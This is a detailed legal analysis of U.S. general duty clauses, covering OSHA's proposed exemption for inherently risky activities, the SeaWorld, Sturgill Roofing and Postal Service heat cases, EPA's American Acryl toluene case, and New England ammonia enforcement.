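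- The employer cannot eliminate it without fundamentally altering or prohibiting the activity.
- The employer has made reasonable efforts to control it, for example with protective equipment, that do not alter the nature of the activity.

The rule lists six sectors where the exemption may apply: live entertainment and performing arts; animal handling and performance; professional and extreme sports; motorsports and high-risk recreation; tactical, defense and combat simulation training; and hazard-based media and journalism. The list is not exhaustive. OSHA left the key terms undefined and asked for suggestions.

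SeaWorld might not qualify. The D.C. Circuit found that barriers and distance would not fundamentally change the shows, and under that finding the company fails the second condition. OSHA apparently thinks SeaWorld would qualify, because it lists "marine shows" among the activities it doubts it can regulate. The proposed text does not settle the disagreement between Rogers and Kavanaugh, since each could apply it and reach the same conclusion as in 2014.

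OSHA's legal argument rests on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court relied on this idea in 2022 when it blocked OSHA's rule requiring vaccination or testing for Covid-19. The argument fits poorly with OSHA's own estimates that the proposal would affect about 1,500 workers and 514 employers and save about $514,000 a year. These figures are largely guesses, but if they are even roughly right, the question is not a major one. OSHA answers that the doctrine could apply if the agency used the power broadly.

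On the employers' side, Mondaq's *OSHA's Proposed General Duty Clause Modifications*, a law-firm article, defended the proposal as covering only a "discrete set" of activities and accused its critics of misunderstanding it. *OSHA Proposal Narrows Catch-All Clause for Violations*, from the road builders' trade association ARTBA, also favored the proposal but read it much more broadly, suggesting that it might stop OSHA from citing contractors when motorists drive into a work zone and hit workers. Road work isn't on OSHA's list, so this reading lends support to the critics. The Regulatory Review's *Proposed OSHA Rule Is Dangerous for Workers and the Law* warned that the open-ended list would leave the Labor Department free to extend the exemption to other parts of the economy.

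OSHA accepted comments on the proposal until November 1, 2025. Pennsylvania's labor department and officials from other states, including California, Illinois and New York, filed a joint objection. According to Wright (2025), in *Interpretation of the General Duty Clause/Limitation for Inherently Risky Professional Activities*, the states argued that the law already accounts for hazards that nobody can eliminate, because OSHA must always prove that abatement is feasible. They said that the proposal contradicted the statute and decades of case law, that the major questions doctrine did not apply, and that millions of workers could lose protection. The Economic Policy Institute's *EPI comment on OSHA's "Interpretation of the General Duty Clause" proposed rule* "strongly" opposed any limit on the clause's scope. The consumer group Public Citizen, in *Comments to OSHA on Proposed Interpretation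 of General Duty Clause*, urged the agency not to go ahead.

The states make a good point about feasibility. If a precaution would destroy an activity, OSHA can already lose on the fourth element, after both sides have presented evidence about that activity. Under the proposal, the parties would instead argue about whether the clause applies at all. An employer would still have to show reasonable efforts, but only efforts that did not change the activity.

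The proposal appears to have been neither finalized nor withdrawn by early December 2026. Orr & Reno's *OSHA Regulatory Agenda 2026*, a law firm's summary of the agency's plans, still listed it, with public hearings due in August. But David Keeling, the head of OSHA, set out the August schedule in a memo, *Hearing and Post-Hearing Procedures for OSHA's Proposed Deregulatory Rules* (2026), and none of its four hearings covered the general duty clause. So the 2014 decision still stands, and employers remain under the duty as the majority described it. A final rule could be challenged in court, since the D.C. Circuit held in the General Dynamics case that OSHA cannot release employers from a statutory duty by regulation. But a successful challenge might not help workers much, because nobody can make OSHA issue a citation.

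### Describing the product

Rogers and Kavanaugh both treated a remedy that would shut down a business as beyond OSHA's power under the clause, but they disagreed about what SeaWorld's business was. A barrier is a safety measure if SeaWorld sells shows with killer whales, but it removes the product if SeaWorld sells the sight of a person in close contact with one.

Rogers relied on what had happened when SeaWorld changed its shows. That test is sensible but hard to apply where nobody has yet tried to do without the danger. It also might not protect tackling, since a football league could probably survive in some form without it. Kavanaugh would let the sports and entertainment industries define their own products, subject to legislatures and the courts. A company could then put a danger beyond OSHA's reach by making it part of the act. The same difficulty would arise with an AI model if the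 capabilities that make it dangerous were also the ones its customers paid for. The D.C. Circuit did not say how to distinguish a hazard that an employer can remove from a danger that is the product itself, and OSHA's proposal does not define "fundamentally altering".

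## Heat: a general duty in place of a missing standard

A great many employers have people working in summer heat. OSHA has never issued a specific standard for heat, so the general duty has been the main federal protection for these workers for decades.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 479 workers killed by heat from 2011 to 2022, about 40 a year. The true number is probably higher, because the symptoms of heat illness often resemble those of other conditions. In *Congress may kill the federal heat rule before OSHA can*, Garza (2026) reports that three out of four workers who die from heat do so in their first week on the job. New workers are especially at risk because the body needs days to adjust to heat, a process called acclimatization.

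OSHA's citations are few by comparison. The law firm Bradley (2024) gives the agency's own count as at least 348 general duty citations for heat between 1986 and 2023, or about nine a year. The rate roughly doubled, from about six a year up to 2000 to about 11 a year afterwards, but it stayed well below the number of deaths. (Some of those deaths occurred in states that run their own programs.)

### A. H. Sturgill Roofing

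On August 1, 2012, a crew from A. H. Sturgill Roofing, a firm with 36 employees, was replacing the flat roof of a bank in Miamisburg, Ohio. It was the first day with Sturgill for a 60-year-old temporary worker whom the court records call M.R. He had spent the previous three years on the night shift at an air-conditioned printing plant. The foreman, Leonard Brown, gave him the lightest job, throwing old roofing into a truck below, showed him the water, and told him to ask if he needed an extra break. Brown noticed that M.R. was dressed all in black and knew this was wrong for a hot roof, but said nothing because M.R. had told him he had done roofing before. At about 11:40 a.m., with the air temperature at about 82°F, M.R. collapsed. His body temperature had reached 105.4°F, and he died three weeks later of complications from heat stroke.

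OSHA cited A.H. Sturgill Roofing for exposing its crew to "excessive heat" and for inadequate training, and proposed penalties of $8,820. An administrative law judge upheld both charges. In *Secretary of Labor v. A.H. Sturgill Roofing, Inc* (2019), the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission voted two to one to throw them out.

The majority held that OSHA had failed to prove two of the four elements, a hazard and a feasible remedy. To prove the hazard, OSHA relied on a National Weather Service chart of the heat index, which combines temperature and humidity. The index peaked at 85°F that morning, within "caution", the lowest of the chart's four warning levels. The chart's warnings apply to "prolonged exposure or strenuous activity", and the majority found no proof of either. The crew had spent two hours in the caution range, nobody had established how long counted as prolonged, and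 the witnesses described the work as moderate at most. According to the chart, full sun can add "up to" 15 degrees. The judge had added all 15 and OSHA's medical expert had added 7.5, but the majority saw no basis for either figure.

M.R.'s death did not change the view of the two commissioners in the majority. He had congestive heart failure and hepatitis C, but the company did not know this. The commissioners reasoned that laws against age and disability discrimination would have prevented it from asking about his health.

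Commissioner Cynthia Attwood dissented. Brown, who had 18 years of roofing experience, had estimated that the roof was about ten degrees hotter than the ground, which would put the heat index at 95°F, in the "extreme caution" range. The crew also had at least two more hours of hot work ahead. The coroner had testified that he would not expect M.R.'s heart disease to raise his body temperature. Attwood seems to have had the stronger argument about the conditions on the roof. But an employer who consulted the chart that morning would have found only its mildest warning, which gives some support to the majority.

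OSHA had proposed five remedies: acclimatization, suitable clothing, a formal schedule of work and rest, required drinking, and monitoring for symptoms. The majority read these as alternatives, so Sturgill needed to have carried out only one adequately. It found that OSHA had not proved the company's efforts inadequate on three. OSHA had hurt its own case by writing in its accident summary that Sturgill appeared to have an "informal acclimatization program" for M.R.

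Attwood thought it illogical to treat the measures as alternatives, since workers who drink water still need to adjust to heat. She also cited an OSHA publication in evidence, which recommended starting new workers at half the normal workload and time in the heat and building up to the full amount by the fifth day. Sturgill had no such schedule and relied on M.R. to ask for breaks, which the administrative law judge had thought a temporary worker would be reluctant to do on his first day.

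The Commission's chairman, Heather MacDougall, joined the majority but wanted to go further. She argued that heat is inherent in outdoor work and cited *Pelron*, the decision that SeaWorld had used to defend its whale shows. She also complained that employers could not tell from the term "excessive heat" what they had to prevent. If the Commission had adopted her reasoning, OSHA would have had great difficulty using the clause for outdoor heat.

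### The Postal Service cases

In the summer of 2016, seven letter carriers in five cities fell ill on their routes, and OSHA issued five citations to the US Postal Service. In the Houston case, according to the Review Commission judge's decision, OSHA proposed a penalty of $124,709 and asked for changes across the organization. The judge dismissed all five citations. In February 2023 the Commission upheld four of the dismissals in *Secretary of Labor v. United States Postal Service*, but it disagreed with the judge about the hazard.

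OSHA had better evidence this time. Two heat specialists, relying largely on their own research and expertise, testified that the conditions on each route were dangerous. They considered the weather, how far the carriers walked, and how much they carried. One carrier in San Antonio had walked five miles with a 30-pound satchel when the heat index was above 100°F. One of the Postal Service's experts came close to agreeing with them when he wrote that its precautions reduced the hazard.

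The Postal Service also called an economist, who calculated that a carrier's chance of heat illness on a given workday was close to zero. The Commission replied that his average included carriers in Alaska and in air-conditioned vans. He had also treated odds below one in 20 as statistically insignificant. By that test, heat would count as a significant risk only if 5% of the country's roughly 300,000 carriers fell ill every workday.

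The ruling on the hazard did not fully settle when heat is excessive, though National Law Review's *OSHA Fails to Prove Feasible, Effective Abatement for Excessive Heat Hazard* (2023) described it as resolving a question open since 2019. Commissioner Amanda Wood Laihow agreed that these carriers had faced a hazard, but wrote that she might decide differently in a case with similar conditions. She observed that what counts as excessive in Maine might not in Texas, and she expected a future OSHA standard to supply the criteria.

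#### Why rest breaks failed

The Commission accepted that OSHA had proposed its measures as parts of one program rather than as alternatives. OSHA therefore had to prove only that one measure was feasible and effective and that the Postal Service had not adequately carried it out, but it failed to do so in four of the five cities.

Carriers could already take extra breaks in hot weather, although OSHA alleged that the Postal Service discouraged this in practice. OSHA wanted them to rest more as the heat rose, but never specified how much or at what temperature. Its experts suggested that carriers might need 15 to 45 minutes of rest every hour. The only cost estimate came from a Postal Service economist, who put one extra five-minute break at about $50 million a year and an acclimatization program at about the same. OSHA argued that the Postal Service could afford the combined $100 million.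 But OSHA never claimed that five more minutes would be enough, and it had no cost estimate for the longer breaks its experts suggested.

The Commission doubted that the Postal Service could afford even $100 million. The Postal Service had lost billions of dollars between 2016 and 2018, and its executives expected it to run out of cash in 2024. OSHA replied that it could raise prices or borrow, and that Congress would not let it fail, but the Commission found little evidence for any of this. The concern in *National Realty* about measures that threaten an employer's survival therefore helped an employer with hundreds of thousands of workers, though it had seemed most relevant to small firms. Longer breaks would also have disrupted a tightly timed delivery network, and the Postal Service could not change carriers' hours without negotiating with their unions.

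OSHA was equally vague about some of its other proposals. It recommended a "virtual buddy system" without specifying how often carriers should contact each other. It also recommended analyzing the Postal Service's illness records, but didn't explain what the Postal Service should do with the results. Its proposal for air-conditioned trucks was more concrete, but the Postal Service had begun the process of replacing its fleet only in 2014, and OSHA did not explain how that process could have finished by the summer of 2016.

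#### The untrained supervisor in Des Moines

The Review Commission reached a different result in the fifth case. On June 9, 2016, a carrier in Des Moines, Iowa, texted her supervisor that she felt unwell because of the heat. The supervisor offered water but did not see the carrier's reply asking for ice. At about 3 p.m. the carrier drove back to the station, vomiting out of the window on the way. Colleagues described her as dazed and shaking. The supervisor called the station manager, who, as the supervisor recalled, said the carrier should finish her route. The supervisor then told the carrier to do so.

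The supervisor had been in the job for six months and had received no heat training beyond some emails and a poster. Some carriers also missed the safety talks, which were usually at about 8 a.m., because they started work at 9:30. The Commission found that training all of these people was feasible and would have materially reduced the danger. It sent the case back to the judge to decide the remaining elements.

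OSHA succeeded on this point because it could name a modest, specific step that the Postal Service was already taking for other staff but had left out here. A case about rest is harder to prove, because almost every employer allows some rest and OSHA has to show in each case how much more the workers needed.

### Enforcement after the decisions

OSHA can still cite employers for heat. Employers' representatives generally welcomed Sturgill, but Business Insurance's *OSHA use of general duty clause in citations troubles commissioners* reported that some experts thought the decision depended on very specific facts. After the Postal Service decisions, OSHA has a clearer way to prove the hazard, but it also has to present a definite schedule of breaks and a credible estimate of their cost at a hearing, which is a lot of work when the penalty is as small as Sturgill's.

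A standard would shift much of this burden. Brad Hammock, a former OSHA lawyer who later filed a brief for the home builders' association in Sturgill, explained the difference to *Safety+Health* magazine. When OSHA writes a standard, it has to show that the required measures are feasible. An employer that contests a later citation must prove that they are not. Under the general duty clause, OSHA has to prove feasibility in each case.

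OSHA started a National Emphasis Program for heat in 2022 to direct inspectors to the most dangerous workplaces, and revised it on April 10, 2026. Occupational Health & Safety's *Federal Heat Safety Enforcement Program Extended Through 2031* (2026) reported that the revision gave inspectors and employers clearer checklists. The program gives priority to 55 high-risk industries. According to the law firm Sidley's *Hot Off the Press* (2026), inspectors will visit workplaces in these industries on days with an official heat warning or advisory, and will also give priority to sites where heat has killed or sickened workers. Sidley thought the main uncertainty was how much OSHA would use unannounced inspections rather than wait for an incident. Facilities Management Advisor notes that OSHA has often cited employers for heat only after a death or hospitalization.

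### The proposed federal standard

On August 30, 2024, OSHA proposed a heat standard for indoor and outdoor work in general industry, construction, shipping and agriculture. Employers would have to implement a heat safety plan when the heat index reached 80°F and take additional measures above 90°F. They would also have to increase new workers' exposure gradually over several days. The 80°F duties would have applied on Sturgill's roof, where the index reached 85°F, and OSHA would not have had to prove that this level of heat was dangerous.

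The proposal has since stalled. OSHA held hearings in June and July 2025 and accepted comments until October 30. The government's July 2026 regulatory agenda listed a supplemental proposal for December 2026 and, according to AIHA (2026), an association of industrial hygienists, final action for October 2027. An agency may issue a supplemental proposal if it has substantially changed the original or if considerable time has passed (Safety+Health, *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda*). Jordan Barab, a senior OSHA official from 2009 to 2017, expects a much weaker version and thinks it "highly unlikely" that any heat standard will appear under the current administration (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *New Regulatory Agenda Updates OSHA Standards Action*).

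A bill by Representative Mark Messmer, H.R. 6213, would forbid OSHA to finalize its proposed heat rule or "any substantially similar standard", as quoted in Aggregates and Mining Today's *Bill Aimed at Ending OSHA Efforts to Finalize Proposed Heat Rule* (2026). A House committee approved the bill on a party-line vote in July 2026. It will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress convenes in January 2027. Occupational Health & Safety's *The Future of OSHA and NIOSH in 2027* (2026) notes that Democrats are due to take control of both houses then.

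Messmer calls a federal rule redundant because states can write their own. Seven have done so: California, Colorado, Maryland, Minnesota, Nevada, Oregon and Washington. Texas and Florida have barred their cities from setting heat rules, so workers there depend on the federal general duty. The state rules also differ in kind. Barab describes Nevada's as a weak performance standard, which sets a goal and lets employers choose how to meet it. This may leave employers with some of the same uncertainty as the general duty. The 2024 federal proposal was closer to a specification standard, which prescribes the steps employers must take.

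### Whether the clause delayed a rule

OSHA was citing employers for heat by 1986, but its *Heat Injury and Illness Prevention in Outdoor and Indoor Work Settings Rulemaking* dates the current attempt at a standard only to 2021. For those 35 years, the clause let the agency act in the worst cases without writing a rule, which may have made the lack of one easier to tolerate. The emphasis program could have the same effect now. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *OSHA Refines Heat Enforcement Strategy While Federal Heat Rule Remains Pending* describes it as OSHA's operative enforcement directive while there is no standard.

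But the clause probably was not the main cause of the delay. Business groups oppose the heat rule because of its cost, and they would have opposed it without the clause too. OSHA's rulemaking is also slow where a standard already exists. Its plan to modernize the process safety standard is still on its long-term agenda. General duty cases can even help lead to a rule. According to Hammock, OSHA used the clause in its early years against hazards that now have their own standards. Without the clause, OSHA would have had very little in federal law to use against dangerous heat while the rulemaking dragged on.

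This arrangement has left employers uncertain about what they must do. A passage from the Sturgill decision, quoted in a JD Supra commentary, criticized the clause for having become a "gotcha" and a "catch-all". Employers still have to decide for themselves when heat becomes dangerous, and even how to measure it. Occupational Health & Safety's *The Heat Stress Standard and the Employer's Decision Dilemma* (2026) compares the heat index with wet bulb globe temperature, which also reflects sun and wind, and suggests that an employer's choice between them may matter more than the regulation itself. Barab reports that even among companies that dislike regulation, many would accept a weak heat standard now because they fear that a later Democratic administration would write a strong one.

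## American Acryl: what the Clean Air Act duty requires

The Clean Air Act clause is more specific than the OSH Act clause about what a business must do, but less clear about which businesses it covers. Because Congress never defined "extremely hazardous substance", the owner of an unlisted chemical may not know whether the clause applies. After one of its tanks exploded, American Acryl, a company with a plant in Texas, argued that the clause did not apply, and an EPA administrative law judge had to interpret it.

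### The explosion and the complaint

On December 9, 2009, an explosion and fire destroyed a tank of toluene, a common, flammable industrial chemical found in gasoline, at American Acryl's plant in Harris County, Texas. Two employees went to the hospital for observation. Joseph Goins, the general manager at the time, said a large amount of oxygen had reached the tank, which the company had not foreseen. The unburned toluene mixed with water and firefighting materials and stayed within the concrete containment around the tank. The company kept the unit shut for seven months while it investigated the cause and made changes.

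American Acryl had installed an alarm that sensed oxygen. EPA alleged that the company turned the sensor off after 150 warnings, believing that it was malfunctioning, and kept operating the tank. American Acryl said it had responded to the alarm, but that its actions had not dealt with the unforeseen source of the oxygen. It also said it had not recognized that large volumes of oxygen could get in. That is a slightly narrower claim than saying nobody had thought of oxygen as a danger, which would be hard to make given the alarm.

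EPA filed a one-count complaint on December 8, 2010, alleging that the company had failed to maintain a safe facility and to take the steps necessary to prevent releases. It proposed a penalty of $37,500, but told the judge that the matter carried "significant national precedence" and that many of its offices needed to help answer the company's motion to dismiss, according to EPA's *Order Granting Motion for Extension of Time* (2011). A ruling that toluene fell outside the clause would have cast doubt on EPA's power over many other unlisted chemicals.

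### What operators have to do

The clause does not specify how an operator should carry out the three duties. EPA's 2000 guidance provides the detail, mostly by listing what operators "should" do and what inspectors should ask for.

#### Identify hazards

An operator first identifies the chemical's hazards, such as toxicity or flammability. It then considers the process, including temperature, pressure, the location of the equipment and the mistakes people might make. It uses this analysis and past accidents at the site and in the industry to develop scenarios for how the chemical could escape. For each scenario, it estimates how much would escape, how quickly and for how long, then models how far the chemical would travel and whom it would reach. EPA notes that several modeling programs are free, which helps small firms.

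The guidance describes several ways to find scenarios. A checklist is the simplest, but it misses the hazards of an unusual process. A hazard and operability study, the most common formal method in the chemical industry, examines what would happen if each vessel, pipe, valve, controller or human task departed from its intended limits. A fault tree starts with the accident and works backward to the combination of failures that could cause it. EPA's example is a fire, which requires a flammable substance, an oxidant and a source of ignition at the same time. In a tank of toluene, the flammable substance is always present, so anyone who drew such a tree would have to ask how oxygen might get in. For a simple project, EPA accepts a session in which a team asks "what if" questions about each piece of equipment and each step.

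#### Design and maintain a safe facility

EPA prefers that operators first switch to a less hazardous chemical or keep less of the existing one on site, which it considers "usually the most effective way to prevent accidents". Operators should also follow the design codes for their chemical and process, and update equipment as the codes change. For flammable materials, EPA mentions making vessels inert, which removes the conditions for a fire inside them.

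Maintaining the facility involves more than repairs. Operators should write procedures that set upper and lower limits for each process variable and explain what to do when a variable goes outside them. They should train workers and test their competence, schedule preventive maintenance, and reassess the hazards before they change a process. They should also investigate accidents and near misses, and record their reasons for rejecting any recommendation. EPA also recommends audits, generally by an outsider.

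These recommendations show why the alarm mattered so much to EPA's case. Either the 150 warnings were correct and the tank was outside its safe limits, or they were false and a safety device needed repair. In both cases, switching the sensor off and continuing to operate seems unlikely to meet this part of the duty.

#### Minimize consequences

Operators should base an emergency plan on the release scenarios they have identified. The plan should cover whom a release would endanger, how to stop it, what equipment is available and how to notify local responders. The guidance also recommends sharing drafts with the local emergency planning committee and running regular exercises. American Acryl's concrete containment, which by Goins's account kept the toluene from spreading, would probably have counted in the company's favor here, but it would not have excused a failure to prevent the explosion.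 The Senate committee that wrote the clause said it preferred measures that prevent accidents to those that limit the damage.

This list overlaps heavily with Program 3 of the RMP rules. A site below the threshold avoids the filing and the fixed intervals, but EPA expects it to do much of the same work. EPA acknowledges that the clause "does not prescribe these measures", and operators have more freedom in how they do the work. A small site with one simple process can do much less than a refinery.

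### OSHA's test and industry codes

Congress modeled the duty on the OSH Act's general duty clause, so EPA uses OSHA's test for a violation. As a guide for EPA, the legislative history cites *Secretary of Labor v. Duriron Company* (1983), a Review Commission decision that sets out the test's four elements.

In its guidance, EPA then restates the test for chemical sites in looser terms. It drops "serious" from the harm that a release must be likely to cause, and it drops "feasible" and "materially" from the requirement that the operator could have eliminated or reduced the hazard. These omissions may be careless drafting. Even if they are deliberate, a footnote in agency guidance cannot lower the burden that Congress set, and the Senate committee wrote of "all feasible actions". An operator that fought EPA in court would have a strong argument for holding the agency to OSHA's version.

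EPA also relies on industry codes, as OSHA does. It argued that if a code exists, an operator should have known about the hazard, and alleged that industry standards existed for American Acryl's tank.

Following the codes is only a minimum. EPA can demand more where a code is inadequate or where a site has conditions that no code addresses. For example, an operator could build a vessel to every applicable code and still leave it exposed to shrapnel from a neighboring process. If there is no code, the operator must identify the hazards and choose suitable measures itself. However, EPA accepts that unusual circumstances can make a code inapplicable.

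A small operator can generally look up a published code and follow it, but it is much less able to predict that EPA will find the code inadequate. EPA's case would be weakest against a small operator that had followed such a code, unless earlier accidents had already shown the industry that the code did not work.

### The June 2011 ruling

In EPA's *Order on Respondent's Motion to Dismiss*, dated June 2, 2011, an administrative law judge refused to dismiss the complaint against American Acryl. The order only allowed the case to continue, and an interim order from an administrative law judge does not bind the federal courts. But American Acryl had challenged the general duty clause on several grounds, and the judge's answers help explain what the clause means.

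#### No release needed

The Act defines an accidental release as an unanticipated emission into the ambient (outside) air. The tank had exploded before the toluene escaped, so American Acryl's first defense was that no release had caused any harm.

The judge held that EPA did not need to prove a release. Congress wrote the section to "prevent" releases and told operators to identify hazards that "may result" from them, so the duty must exist before anything has escaped. Like OSHA, EPA also does not have to prove an injury.

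The company made a better argument in its reply. It conceded that an operator can breach the duty without a release, but said that EPA had chosen the wrong hazard. It argued that the toluene was explosive because of the unusual conditions inside a closed tank and posed no such risk once it was outside. If that is right, the explosion was mainly a danger to workers and a matter for OSHA. EPA had already argued that unsafe storage that could have caused a fire or explosion was enough to breach the duty, because explosions are evidence of a risk to the public. The judge left this dispute for a hearing. EPA's position seems more sensible, since an explosion that destroys a tank leaves the chemical uncontained. But EPA would still have had to show that toluene escaping from this plant could do serious harm.

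#### Ignorance is no defense

The company also argued that it had complied because it did not recognize the hazard. It cited *National Realty* and EPA guidance, both of which limit the duty to recognized hazards. The judge replied that the industry's knowledge counts too, and that a test based only on what the operator knew could "reward intentional ignorance". The Senate committee said the duty covers hazards known at the facility and hazards others have identified at similar facilities in the same industry.

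The question for a hearing was therefore whether any hazard assessment American Acryl had done met industry practice. The company said it had assessed the process without finding the oxygen hazard, but it did not say it had used accepted methods. EPA implied that the company would have found the hazard if it had followed guidelines the American Institute of Chemical Engineers published in 1985.

The Clean Air Act clause is more demanding than its OSH Act counterpart because it requires operators to look for hazards, and an operator that fails to look violates the law by that failure alone. The OSH Act has no separate duty to look, and the *General Dynamics* decision can even give an employer a reason not to. The Clean Air Act duty is limited, however, because the judge measured the assessment against industry custom and practice. An operator that used accepted methods competently and still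 missed a new hazard would have a good defense.

American Acryl objected that the complaint had not mentioned a poor hazard assessment and that EPA was adding a new charge in its response. The judge disagreed because EPA had accused the company of not taking "such steps as are necessary" to prevent releases, and a hazard assessment is one of those steps. In *National Realty*, OSHA lost because it proposed its remedies too late for the company to answer them. American Acryl had less reason to object because its case had not yet reached a hearing.

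#### Fair notice

American Acryl's remaining argument was that the clause, as EPA had applied it, was unconstitutionally vague. A law is void for vagueness if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at its meaning. The judge noted that courts are more tolerant of vagueness in economic rules with civil penalties. The Supreme Court explained why in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982): businesses can consult the law before they act and may be able to ask the agency what it means, and a civil penalty is less severe than a criminal one. The D.C. Circuit had already upheld the OSH Act clause against a similar challenge in 1983, on the understanding that it covers only preventable hazards. (EPA can ask for a criminal prosecution over a knowing breach of the Clean Air Act duty, and a defendant in such a case could demand the stricter test.)

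Asking EPA what the duty requires is less attractive than the Supreme Court made it sound. In its guidance, EPA offers operators technical help, including safety audits that used to be voluntary, but warns that it may now treat the deficiencies it finds as violations. A small firm that is unsure whether it complies therefore takes a risk by inviting EPA to check.

Even under the lenient test, an agency must give fair notice of how it interprets the law. The judge quoted a D.C. Circuit decision under which a company acting in good faith should be able to read the agency's regulations and other public statements and identify its standards with "ascertainable certainty". EPA relied on industry codes, its 2000 guidance and the notice published with its 1994 list of chemicals. In that notice, EPA had stressed that unlisted chemicals might also threaten a community.

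American Acryl could therefore hardly claim surprise that the clause covered some unlisted chemicals. It is less clear whether the company should have known that toluene was one of them, since the judge found little evidence that others had treated it as extremely hazardous. The guidance is also imperfect notice, because in it EPA reserves the right to depart from the document and to change it without telling the public. The judge did not make a final ruling on vagueness because the facts about the toluene and the cause of the explosion were still missing.

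### How much toluene is enough

The judge defined "extremely hazardous substance" using the criteria that Congress had set for EPA's list. Under these criteria, the term covers any substance whose accidental release is known to cause, or "may reasonably be anticipated to cause", acute and serious harm to people or the environment. This definition could cover far more than the 140 substances that EPA listed in 1994. EPA applied the term to titanium and zirconium in a case against AL Solutions. EPA believes that zirconium dust ignited and caused an explosion at the company's West Virginia plant in 2010. In a case against GAC Chemical in Maine, EPA applied the term to sulfuric acid. Both companies settled.

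The legislative history on toluene is ambiguous. The Senate bill included it in an initial list of 25 extremely hazardous substances. One senator objected that toluene and some of the others were widely used and had not been involved in "Bhopal-like incidents", and the Act as passed did not list it. Because the clause also covers unlisted substances, Congress may have concluded that toluene wasn't dangerous enough for the clause, or only that it didn't belong on the list.

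EPA asked the judge to find toluene extremely hazardous based on three safety data sheets, which it said described the chemical as toxic, volatile and corrosive. The judge declined because the sheets could not establish whether a release from this plant would cause acute, serious harm, especially as nobody had yet established how much toluene was there. Because toluene is unlisted, it has no threshold quantity. The judge therefore wrote that it remained an issue whether the company had "a sufficient quantity of toluene" to make it an extremely hazardous substance.

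The judge's approach is hard to reconcile with EPA's 2020 fact sheet, in which EPA tells operators that the duty applies to a regulated or other extremely hazardous substance in "any amount". For listed chemicals such as ammonia, EPA's position is well supported, because the clause covers them by name and mentions no quantity. For unlisted chemicals, the judge's approach would bring back a quantity threshold through the definition of "extremely hazardous substance" without specifying the amount, so the owner of a few drums of toluene could not look up whether the clause applied.

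EPA can reasonably argue that a substance is a kind of chemical, and that toluene is the same chemical in a drum as in a storage tank. Congress also told EPA to choose the substances for its list and to set a quantity for each, which suggests that it saw danger and quantity as separate questions. But the judge applied a definition based on the effects of a release, which depend on how much could be released. If quantity were irrelevant, the clause could apply to trivial amounts of thousands of ordinary chemicals.

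The two readings probably lead to the same result in most cases. Even if any amount of toluene brings a site under the clause, EPA must still prove that the hazard was likely to cause serious harm, and a few drums would often not be enough. The choice of reading matters more before an accident, because if the clause does not apply, the owner has no duty under it to assess the hazard, although the owner may need some assessment to find out whether the clause applies.

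The Senate committee had suggested a simpler way to classify unlisted chemicals, which was to presume that a substance was extremely hazardous if its release caused death, serious injury or substantial property damage. The judge pointed out that Congress did not include this presumption in the Act. It would not have helped EPA anyway, because the agency had not disputed the company's claim that the release itself hurt nobody. Yet EPA's *Which chemicals are covered by the general duty provisions?*, a web page last updated in July 2025, still quotes the presumption with no warning that Congress left it out of the Act.

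### A settlement about water

EPA also cited an earlier settlement to support its case. In 2003 an explosion at D.D. Williamson's plant in Kentucky killed an employee and released a cloud of ammonia into a residential neighborhood. The company settled in 2009. EPOnline's *Two Manufacturers Answer for No General Duty of Care* (2009) reported that it and First Chemical, which had an explosion in Mississippi in 2002, agreed to pay a combined $1,331,000 and make corrections. EPA argued that the D.D. Williamson case showed a court had recognized even water as a possible extremely hazardous substance, so toluene could surely qualify too.

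The judge gave this argument almost no weight. The case had ended in an unpublished consent decree, a settlement that a court approves, and its facts were substantially different. D.D. Williamson had stated in the decree that it made "no admission of law or fact" about EPA's allegations. So no court had decided, after hearing both sides, whether water should be treated as extremely hazardous. The company might have settled to avoid the cost of a trial or the risk of a larger penalty, whatever it thought of EPA's theory.

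EPA's complaints in other cases are no better as precedent, as American Acryl pointed out, because they contain only the agency's allegations. EPA can therefore apply the clause to one unlisted chemical after another without a court confirming that it may. But an operator willing to contest a case can make EPA argue from the beginning that the clause applies.

American Acryl most likely settled, in which case no judge ever decided how much toluene was enough. On June 16, 2011, two weeks after the ruling, Susan Biro, EPA's chief administrative law judge, told the parties to hold settlement talks by July 1 and file any agreement by July 29. In EPA's *Prehearing Order* she reminded them that a hearing would be expensive and that a settlement would let them control the outcome. EPA's online docket entry, *American Acryl N.A., L.L.C*, lists the case as closed but gives no outcome or penalty.

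## Small ammonia plants and the Danvers explosion: enforcement before and after accidents

EPA's case against American Acryl began after a tank exploded, and OSHA cited National Realty, SeaWorld and Sturgill Roofing after someone died. In 2018 EPA's New England office tried using the Clean Air Act's general duty clause before accidents happened, by asking small ammonia plants whether they had ever reviewed their hazards. By contrast, federal enforcement at an ink plant in Danvers, Massachusetts, began only after a 2006 explosion destroyed the building.

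### The New England initiative

In March 2016 an ammonia release at Stavis Seafoods in South Boston killed an employee and closed nearby streets. Six months later, according to the refrigeration news site Cooling Post, EPA used the general duty clause to order the company to remove all ammonia from its plant and keep it out until the dangerous conditions had been dealt with.

EPA (2020) estimated that about 80% of New England's ammonia refrigeration sites hold less than 10,000 pounds, which puts them below the RMP threshold. In 2018 EPA's New England office began a pilot program for these sites. It concentrated on the first of the clause's three duties, to identify hazards, which is also the easiest to check by letter. EPA can write to a company to ask whether it has a written hazard review, but an inspector has to visit to find a rusted valve.

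The office started with training. It held ammonia safety sessions in all six New England states, a webinar, a course for ice rinks, and emergency drills for plants and responders. It also wrote to plants and their refrigeration contractors. It then sent selected companies a formal information request asking whether they had carried out a process hazard review. If a company had not, EPA offered a quick settlement with a reduced penalty, provided the company completed a review with help from an outside expert and met local emergency responders to plan for a release (EPA, 2019).

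By July 2020 EPA had finished three rounds and sent requests to 50 companies. Seven had no review and settled, among them an ice company in Rhode Island and a food distributor in New Hampshire. All 50 told EPA that they now complied with the first duty, but 34 had begun complying only after the outreach started. Those 34 were the seven that settled and 27 that did their reviews without a settlement. If the answers were accurate, about two-thirds of these companies were still violating the most basic part of the clause more than 27 years after it took effect.

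That is a lot of reported compliance for seven small settlements, but the evidence is limited. The companies reported their own compliance to an agency that could penalize them for admitting a violation. EPA counted only whether a review existed, so a hurried review by someone who had never seen the plant would count the same as a good one. Some of the 27 might have done the work anyway, and EPA had no comparison group of plants that received no training or letters.

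The figures also can't show whether the initiative prevented accidents, because they include no count of leaks before or after it. Even with such a count, serious releases are probably too rare for a few years of data from 50 plants to reveal much. An owner may also leave a corroded pipe in place after a review identifies it.

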